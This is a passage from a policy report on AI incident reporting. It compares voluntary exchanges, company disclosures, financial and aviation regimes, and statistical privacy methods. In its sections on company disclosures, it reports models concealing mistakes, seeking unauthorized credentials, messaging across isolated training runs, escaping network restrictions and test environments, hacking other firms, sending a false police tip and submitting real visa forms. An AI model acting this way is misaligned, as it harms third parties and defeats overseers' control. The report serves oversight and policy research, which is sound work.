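The alliance itself would analyze the reports, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The reports would be confidential but not anonymous, because SAFE would know who sent each one. The draft recommends independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings, and would let government agencies join only as "non-controlling observers." A private exchange cannot fine anyone, so its strongest sanction would presumably be expelling a member.

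SAFE remains a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as the current request for comments. The alliance does not appear to have adopted or revised it by early December.

### The missing custodian and safe harbor

TinyFish, an AI company, argues that SAFE copies the aviation system's reporting but not the protections that make people willing to report. SAFE has no independent custodian like NASA and no waiver of penalties like the FAA's, and under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." If a company preserved a full record of its agent's actions to help others learn, that record would also be available to anyone who sued the company.

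Under the decision rule for reporting, with the invented numbers used earlier but no penalty for silence, staying silent costs a company $4 million (0.2 × $20 million). A confidential report costs $1.6 million, so the company would report. If the preserved evidence added more than $2.4 million to the damages it expected to pay, it would stay silent.

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the July attack insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation may well be justified, but other companies could conclude that it is risky to report an incident when the law may not require it.

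Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia who supports SAFE, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. He said this the week the draft came out, before any company had filed a report. The alliance is relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of exchanging information about threats, but most of that information concerns attacks by outsiders, while a SAFE report would often concern an attack by the company's own product.

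Justin Boitano, another Nvidia executive, compared the software that runs an AI agent to a flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does. In aviation, flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, who have legal power to take them. NASA's confidential reporting system does not promise confidentiality for accidents. SAFE would ask companies to volunteer evidence about break-ins that have already harmed someone, the cases in which they would most want the legal protection that SAFE lacks. SAFE's near-miss reports are closer to the aviation model.

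Gabriel Accascina's essay for CircleID proposes that, by default, reports be confidential and lessons public. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe. This rule would prevent a company from using the legal exception to postpone its 30-day report indefinitely. When a reader asked what SAFE could offer without a promise of immunity, Accascina answered that it would at least give the industry a common record.

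### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an older and much smaller exchange. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the six companies agreed to share information about the risks of their most capable models.

Workshop slides published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) list three subjects that members share:

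- **Vulnerabilities and weaknesses** that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as ways to get around its safeguards.
- **Threats** of unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

None of these categories clearly covers an agent that breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative. The second covers cases in which the model is the victim. Members could discuss the incident as a weakness or a dangerous capability, but the list does not specifically include incidents of this kind.

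The forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The slides warn against designing an exchange that inadvertently triggers a legal duty to report. This caution is sensible if it keeps engineers talking to one another, but it also means that members could discuss a serious weakness at length without any government learning of it.

The forum publishes general papers on safety practices, but it does not appear to publish the individual reports its members exchange, or even a count of them, so outsiders cannot judge how candid the members are. They may be fairly candid, since the group is small and each member both gives and receives information. But they are also competitors, and each has a reason to withhold whatever would embarrass it most.

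The forum and SAFE have attracted different companies. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent from the Open Secure AI Alliance at its launch. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into, helped write the SAFE draft. Members of an exchange that includes the victims but not the developers would learn what an intruding agent did to its target, but might never learn why.

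### What companies publish themselves

OpenAI began its own disclosure process in September 2026 by publishing six incidents. In these incidents, its models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to public websites, or communicated between training environments that were supposed to be isolated. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the earliest dated from October 2025, so the public learned of it about 11 months later.

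Under the new process, any employee can flag an incident and, if overruled, appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI plans to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. Under SAFE's draft, affected third parties would be told first. OpenAI's longer timetable applies to publication, and a victim may need time to repair its systems before the incident becomes public. But the public may wait longest to learn about incidents that harmed someone.

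Some of the accounts contain technical lessons that news stories about AI failures usually lack. In one incident, models used a shared internal software store to pass messages between separate training runs. Any developer with a similar store could check its own systems for the same behavior.

OpenAI has also disclosed that on September 20 that year, a research model got around a network restriction and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI had already disclosed the incident before it published a longer account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarized the new material in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026).

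OpenAI said it now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for ways a model could escape its isolated environments. It acknowledged that a more capable model might still escape despite these measures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools.

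The autumn pause was separate from one that OpenAI had announced in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anyone counting such events would have to gather them from company announcements and press reports.

Other developers can use the November account to compare their controls with OpenAI's and check whether they could stop a model as quickly. OpenAI also disclosed that an expensive pause followed the failure, which a company worried only about its reputation might have left out. But OpenAI chose what to include, and readers have no independent record to check the account against, like the police reports NHTSA uses to check for missing crashes.

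Other disclosures came late. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a public health statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a general inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

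A reporting deadline would have helped in the Australian case, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. It would have helped much less in a case Hoefer describes. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October. Most deadlines, including California's, run from discovery, so a company that monitors its models poorly can comply with them and still report months after the event.

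Publication seems to have prompted companies to look harder for incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. A private warning might also have prompted the companies that received it to search, but it would have put less pressure on them and would not have reached everyone else who tests AI agents.

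These disclosures also weaken the claim that companies will be candid only in secret. Anthropic and OpenAI published embarrassing failures under their own names when no US federal law clearly required it. However, Hugging Face had already detected the attack on its systems, and governments were threatening new rules. In October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Companies in that position may expect to gain more from appearing open than they otherwise would. The evidence also leaves out the failures they chose not to publish.

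### Who is left out

Most of these arrangements center on a few large developers, but many other organizations build and run AI agents. Matias and Zhang point out that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for agents. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a self-spreading computer worm that adapts to each new device. Developers don't monitor models that run on other people's computers, so they may never learn of an incident to report.

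SAFE would be open to smaller developers and to deployers, the organizations that use AI systems in their work, but taking part could be difficult for them. A small company that rents a model from a larger one may not have the records needed to explain a failure, or anyone to write a report within four business days. SAFE could reduce this burden by accepting a short first report and asking the model's developer for the rest.

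Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) notes that outside researchers lack legal protection for testing AI systems and have no organized way to report the flaws they find. It proposes a standard report form, legal terms that protect good-faith research, and a central body to send each report to everyone it concerns. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that even experienced researchers often do not know where to report a flaw. Reporting a flaw to one developer does not get the report to others any faster, and many researchers end up posting ways around a model's safeguards on social media.

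Accascina warns that founding members close to the main AI markets will define what counts as an incident before other countries join. He wants public institutions such as the OECD and United Nations bodies to help set the categories and share the lessons without seeing the confidential reports.

People harmed by AI have the smallest role. SAFE's draft provides for notifying affected organizations and any customers whose data may be exposed. It would not cover the faulty credit card model, because the model did not break into any system or leak any data. The bank and its vendor could join SAFE and follow every rule without ever telling the 3,000 refused applicants what had happened. The second bank would not hear of the fault through SAFE either, although a warning about blank employment fields would be easy to write and would not help an attacker.

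## Comparing the cases: which disclosure designs could work for AI

The table sets the nine cases side by side.

| Case | Who reports to whom | Legal protection | What the public sees | Delay | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examinations | Banks to their regulators | Secrecy rules and FOIA Exemption 8 | Almost nothing | 25 years under the 2026 proposals | Nobody has measured candor |
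| Published bank findings | Banks to their regulators | None once published | Named orders, stress-test results, the SVB file | Seven weeks after the failure for SVB | Regulators acted sooner after 1989, and some depositors left |
| Supervisors' accounts of AI | Lenders to the CFPB, banks to MAS | Firms not named | General faults and practices | About six months for MAS | Unknown |
| Aviation (ASRS) | Pilots and others to NASA | Names removed, many penalties waived | De-identified accounts | Urgent alerts come first | Some hazards fixed, but nobody acted on the warnings near Washington |
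| Medical devices | Mostly manufacturers to the FDA | Reporter and hospital not named | Manufacturer, product and account | Up to 20 years for the hidden reports | The FDA reviewed staplers after press coverage |
| Automated driving | Companies to NHTSA | Companies can ask to withhold three fields | Company names and crash details | About two months | Reports have informed investigations |
| EU AI Act | Providers to national authorities or the AI Office | Confidentiality under Article 78 | Mostly what authorities choose to publish | No deadline | Too early to tell |
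| California and New York | Frontier developers to state offices | Exempt from California's records law | California's anonymous annual summary | Up to a year or more | The Hugging Face attack went unreported |
| Voluntary exchanges | Members to INPO, the Frontier Model Forum or SAFE (still a draft) | Private, but no immunity | Little, apart from companies' own accounts | 30 days in SAFE's draft | Developers looked for incidents after OpenAI disclosed one |

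Companies send regulators large numbers of reports under their own names only where the law requires it, as it does for medical devices and automated driving. ASRS, the largest voluntary system, removes names. The main exceptions are the AI developers that published their own failures in 2026, under heavy political pressure.

The best evidence for the candor argument is that air traffic controllers filed more reports once the FAA promised not to discipline them for what they admitted. That evidence concerns punishment rather than publicity, and none of the nine cases includes a comparison of what firms told a regulator before and after their reports became public.

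Protection does not guarantee reports, either. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railroads, modeled on ASRS. Only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part, according to Wei and Heim, and some of those left because they thought the system was ineffective.

In three of the cases, the Federal Reserve, the FDA and the FAA already had the evidence they needed, but outsiders could not see enough of it to press them to act. A lack of candor was not the main problem in these cases.

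A disclosure design for AI therefore has to limit the chance that the public learns the firm's name while still providing published information that other firms or the public can use.

### How well removing a name hides a firm

If *m* firms fit the published details and all are equally likely, a guess at the firm's identity has a 1/*m* chance of being right. Each extra detail reduces *m*. In the table below, the first row uses the number of institutions the FDIC insures and assumes they all use credit models. The last row assumes there are five leading developers, and the other numbers are invented.

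| Published account | Firms that fit | Chance that a guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit model failed | 4,345 | 0.02% |
| A card lender's model failed after an update | 400 | 0.25% |
| The lender bought the model from a named vendor | 12 | 8% |
| The lender was one of that vendor's largest customers | 3 | 33% |
| A frontier developer's model deceived its operators | 5 | 20% |

A regulator's one-sentence account of a failure at a frontier developer could be as risky to publish as a fairly detailed account of a failure at a bank.

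The formula understates the risk when one firm is more likely than the others to have filed a given report. Tesla files about 85% of driver-assistance crash reports. If NHTSA removed the names, a reader who guessed Tesla every time would be right about 85% of the time, however many other companies filed reports.

With the invented numbers in the decision rule for reporting, a firm reports if the chance that the public learns its name is below 0.27. If five developers are equally likely to be responsible for an incident, that chance is 0.20, so the firm reports. If two of them publicly deny involvement, the chance rises to 0.33 and the firm stays silent. These figures probably overstate the deterrent, because a correct guess does less damage than a confirmed name. But suspicion also falls on the four uninvolved developers.

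### Minimum group sizes

Statistical agencies often publish a figure only if enough firms contributed to it. Suppose California's annual summary included a category only if at least five developers reported incidents in it. If three developers reported six cases of models deceiving their operators, the summary would omit all six.

With only five developers in the state, a category would appear only in a year when all five had an incident of that type. If each had a 50% chance of one in a given year, the category would appear in about 3% of years (0.5⁵). Publication would also reveal that all five had failed, which the rule was supposed to hide. The same threshold of five works much better for a larger group. If 60 card lenders each had a 10% chance of a certain fault in a given year, at least five would have it in about 73% of years.

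A publisher must also prevent readers from working out a withheld count by subtraction. If the summary gives a total of 20 incidents and the visible categories add up to 14, the withheld category contains six. The publisher also has to omit a second category or the total.

The lowest useful threshold is three firms, because when only two contribute, each can subtract its own incidents from the total and learn how many the other had. California's law sets no minimum, so Cal OES could use a threshold of three, merge categories or combine several years. Merging categories would make the summary less useful to engineers, who need to know what kind of failure occurred.

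### Adding random noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published figure reveals little about any one contributor. The publisher adds a random number to the true figure, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular firm's reports are in the total. Let *D* be a set of incident reports and *D′* the same set without one firm's reports. For every possible published result *R*, the method must satisfy

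P(R | D) ≤ e^ε × P(R | D′)

and the same must hold with *D* and *D′* exchanged. The privacy parameter, ε, controls the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 1, including a firm's reports can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, or as unlikely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

For a count, the publisher can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is the largest number of incidents one firm can add, divided by ε. If a firm can add at most three incidents and ε is 1, the scale is 3 and the standard deviation is √2 × 3, or about 4.2.

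Noise of this size would change a count of 400 by about 1%, but it would make a count of 4 nearly useless, because the published number would be zero or negative about 13% of the time. A reader of California's first summary could not tell a year with no incidents from a year with several.

The limit of three incidents per firm would make the count least accurate for the firms the public most needs to know about, since a developer with ten incidents would add only three. Privacy loss also accumulates with each release. Four quarterly counts at ε = 1 have a combined guarantee of only ε = 4, which allows a result to be up to 55 times as likely with a firm's data as without it.

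Adding noise could work for bank examiners' findings if they covered hundreds of credit models. It would work well for the thousands of device and crash reports that the FDA and NHTSA receive, but those agencies already publish company names. It suits frontier developers least because they have few incidents and are easy to identify.

### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

Minimum group sizes and added noise usually require a custodian that sees every firm's figures. Secure joint computation lets firms calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone.

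Suppose three banks lost $4 million, $9 million and $2 million because of faulty AI models. In a method called additive secret sharing, each bank splits its loss into three random numbers, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two banks. All the sums use only the last two digits, so 104 counts as 4.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's loss | 37 | 52 | 15 | 104 → 4 |
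| Bank B's loss | 61 | 20 | 28 | 109 → 9 |
| Bank C's loss | 8 | 73 | 21 | 102 → 2 |
| Total each bank announces | 106 → 6 | 145 → 45 | 64 | 115 → 15 |

Each bank adds up the shares it holds and announces the result. The three totals, 6, 45 and 64, add up to 115, which counts as 15, so the banks lost $15 million in all. A bank learns nothing from a single share it receives, because the share is a random number.

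Banks A and B can still work out Bank C's loss if they cooperate. They know the total is 15 and their own losses are 4 and 9, which leaves 2. Better encryption would not prevent this, because they need only the total and their own losses. In a group of 50 banks, 49 would have to collude to work out the remaining bank's loss.

In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2012) developed methods of this kind for financial firms. Regulators or the public could use them to learn totals, correlations and measures of concentration without a trusted third party holding the underlying data. In 2020 Lo and other researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported a cybersecurity pilot, SCRAM, that used encryption for a similar purpose. Six large companies pooled data on their adoption of 171 security measures and their losses from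 49 incidents. The results linked the losses to the security measures that had failed.

The MIT pilot is encouraging because companies contributed figures they normally keep secret, and the results pointed to particular weaknesses. A similar project could show which faults in credit models cost banks the most. The nonprofits in the OCC's proposal could use this method to publish pooled statistics without seeing any individual bank's figures.

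However, hidden figures are hard to check. A bank could enter zero instead of nine, which would lower the total without leaving an obvious trace. The participants must also agree in advance on what to measure, so the method would not reveal the blank-field fault unless someone had already thought to ask about it.

### Delaying publication

Delaying disclosure reduces the harm of publicity, since a bank suffers less from news of a fault it repaired years ago. How much harm the delay itself does depends on who is waiting for the information. In the credit card case, the first bank wrongly refused 3,000 people in eight months, or 375 a month. If the second bank has the same fault at the same scale, a 30-day delay means about 375 more wrongful refusals, and a one-year delay about 4,500.

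It is therefore reasonable to wait a long time before naming the bank, but not before publishing the lesson. If nothing is published until the problem is fixed, the firms that take longest to fix their problems get the longest secrecy. It would be better to publish after the fix or at a fixed deadline, whichever comes first, and to let someone other than the firm grant extensions.

### Public notices and confidential reports

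US cybersecurity rules already require this kind of outside approval for a delay. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to publish a notice of any cybersecurity incident that would matter to investors. The notice describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company.

Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains that a company must file the notice within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay and cannot wait for an investigation to finish. The main exception covers disclosures that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Department of Justice guidelines require the company to set out the facts behind its concern, and the attorney general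 decides whether the exception applies. SAFE's draft appears to have no such check on its 30-day deadline.

The second track is confidential reporting to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but most of it is not yet in force. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which was still under White House review on November 10, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Other organizations can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from disclosure.

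Banks want to weaken the public track. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five financial trade associations ask the SEC to repeal the incident notices and a separate requirement to describe cyber risk management every year. They argue that older, more general disclosure rules already cover material incidents, and that the annual descriptions could help attackers and belong in confidential reports to regulators. The SEC does not appear to have repealed either rule as of early December.

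Another complaint in the letter is that companies' annual descriptions have come to resemble one another. Bank enforcement orders filled up with standard phrases after regulators had to publish them. Repetitive wording is a good reason to ask for specific facts, such as the number of people affected, but a weaker reason to stop publishing.

A two-track system for AI would need a test for public notices that doesn't depend on whether a fault matters to investors. The credit card fault cost the bank about $600,000 a year in lost business, far too little to concern them. A rule could instead require a notice when an AI fault wrongly affects more than, say, 1,000 people. Congress or an agency other than the SEC would probably have to write that rule, because the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has declined to require specific disclosures about AI risks.

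Separate tracks can also create a lot of duplicate paperwork. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 cyber reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of which overlap, and warn that this fragmentation makes the data hard to combine. A single form with a public part and a confidential part would avoid some of this.

### Publishing the fault and the fix

A custodian can also publish what went wrong and how to prevent it, without naming the firm. This might need little detail, as one of Anthropic's disclosures shows. Hoefer describes a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

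A custodian could have warned other developers in two sentences: "A model under test could not load a practice page, so it found the live website and submitted forms there. Check what your agents do when a practice page fails, and block their access to live sites." The warning does not name a company, date or government department, and an engineer could act on it the same day. Most of the CFPB's findings on credit models also meet both conditions. California's incident reports might not, because they can omit the cause and the repair.

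Writing a short new account is safer than redacting the original report. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that investigators may need an AI agent's memory, permissions, tools and messages to understand a security failure in it. Those details could easily identify the developer. The experts they consulted also warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. The custodian should therefore keep the full record under tight control and publish only the short account.

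Custodians also need shared definitions to tell whether several accounts describe the same kind of failure. According to Hoefer, federal guidance published in October 2026 calls events like the visa case "control incidents." In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls, whether or not anyone else is affected. An event does not count if an attacker directed the agent's actions. The two kinds of failure need different fixes, so the distinction would help whoever has to fix them.

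Publishing the fault and the fix preserves more of the lesson than the statistical methods do, and it works even after a single incident. It does not tell the refused applicants which bank made the mistake or show how common the fault is. If a security flaw has no fix yet, the custodian should warn the affected firms privately before publishing.

### Proposals for a national AI incident system

The United States has no national system for collecting AI incidents. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary reporting hub, probably at NIST, an agency that sets technical standards but does not regulate companies. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Those that let the hub share a redacted version of their report with other contributors would get earlier or fuller access to the data. The paper estimated the cost at $10 million to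 $25 million a year.

The plan's best feature is offering access as a reward, because otherwise each firm gains only from its rivals' reports. Its legal protection is weaker than ASRS's. Staff could pass incidents to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, and the proposal says only that they should take steps to minimize retribution. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto's later version of the plan, adds that a statute should guarantee confidentiality. Neither version says exactly what the hub would have to publish.

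A voluntary hub could also repeat the railroads' experience. If two of five frontier developers stayed out, the hub would miss much of the information it was meant to collect. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary model suits AI, partly because competition discourages developers from sharing and partly because the AI industry has almost no labor unions, which help run some aviation programs.

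*Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, summarizes a 2024 proposal to combine mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. It found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare had left out incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Using several sources has worked well for tracking collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of those involving commercial aircraft, with at least ten other sources supplementing the main one.

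A government web form would not be enough to collect reports from the public. In a European survey that Wei and Heim describe, 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% reported it to a government agency. A national system would probably collect more information if companies had to pass on serious complaints from their customers.

The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants reporting to be mandatory for deaths, disruptions of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for near misses. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes an objection from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation. He thinks sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce little useful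 information, and that the reports could lead to lawsuits.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that taking part would reduce a company's risk from lawsuits, because it could show that it had learned from other firms' incidents and acted reasonably. That is true if the company acted on the warnings, but if it read a warning about blank fields and did nothing, the same record would be strong evidence against it. That risk might encourage firms to fix faults, but it would not encourage them to join a voluntary system.

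The Future Society's division between mandatory and voluntary reports fits the evidence fairly well, because companies have little reason to volunteer their worst failures, and reports of near misses are hard to obtain by threat. But its list of severe events would leave out the credit card fault, so mandatory reporting should also cover errors that wrongly deny many people credit, jobs or public benefits.

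Congress has considered several narrower measures:

- PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill under which developers would report their models' dangerous capabilities.
- Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, one of them with rules on incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.
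- DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on a November proposal for a board that would cover both cyber and AI.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to start again.

CSET recommended an investigative board in 2024. Like the NTSB, such a board could ask why a company did not notice a failure sooner, which a reporting system cannot do.

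The White House is moving faster than Congress. In October its AI task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. Developers may trust a defense official with security flaws more than a regulator. But defense agencies are used to keeping secrets, so without a duty to publish, other companies and the public might learn very little from the process.

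### One failure under a combined design

A combined system could require companies to report serious harm to a regulator, while a separate technical office with no power to punish writes the public accounts. Suppose the first bank in the credit card case discovers the blank-field fault itself, and the vendor has sold the same model to 12 banks. The table shows what each group would receive by each date.

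| Recipient | Day 3 | Day 30 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator and technical office | Names of the bank and vendor, software version, first account | Cause, repair and number of people refused | Evidence that the repair worked |
| Vendor's other 11 customers | Private warning to test how the model treats blank fields | Repaired software | Same as the public |
| Refused applicants | Nothing yet | Letter from the bank with the real reason and an offer of a new decision | Same as the public |
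| Other lenders and the public | Nothing yet | The fault and the fix, without the bank or vendor | Vendor and software version, totals for groups of at least five lenders, and how long the warnings took |

The private warning on day 3 does the most good, because the second bank can stop wrongly refusing 375 people a month. Each of the 11 banks knows it did not make the report, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of guessing which bank did. The public account on day 30 reaches banks that built similar models themselves. Outsiders can use the figures published on day 365 to judge whether the regulator and the technical office acted quickly, which they could not do for the FAA or the FDA.

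The letter to the refused applicants is the weakest point. If each of the 3,000 recipients has a one-in-1,000 chance of showing the letter to a journalist, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Removing the bank's name from the public account would then make little difference.

With the invented numbers used earlier, a bank that expects this would stay silent. To change its decision, the chance of discovery would have to rise from 20% to about 65%, or the penalty for silence from $10 million to about $78 million. Dropping the letters would make the bank more willing to report, but it would leave 3,000 people without credit they qualified for. It would be better to keep the letters and make silence riskier, for example by having examiners compare refusal rates before and after software updates and by protecting employees who report faults. If the bank catches the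 faulty update before release, no letters are needed, so this design can offer much stronger secrecy for near misses.
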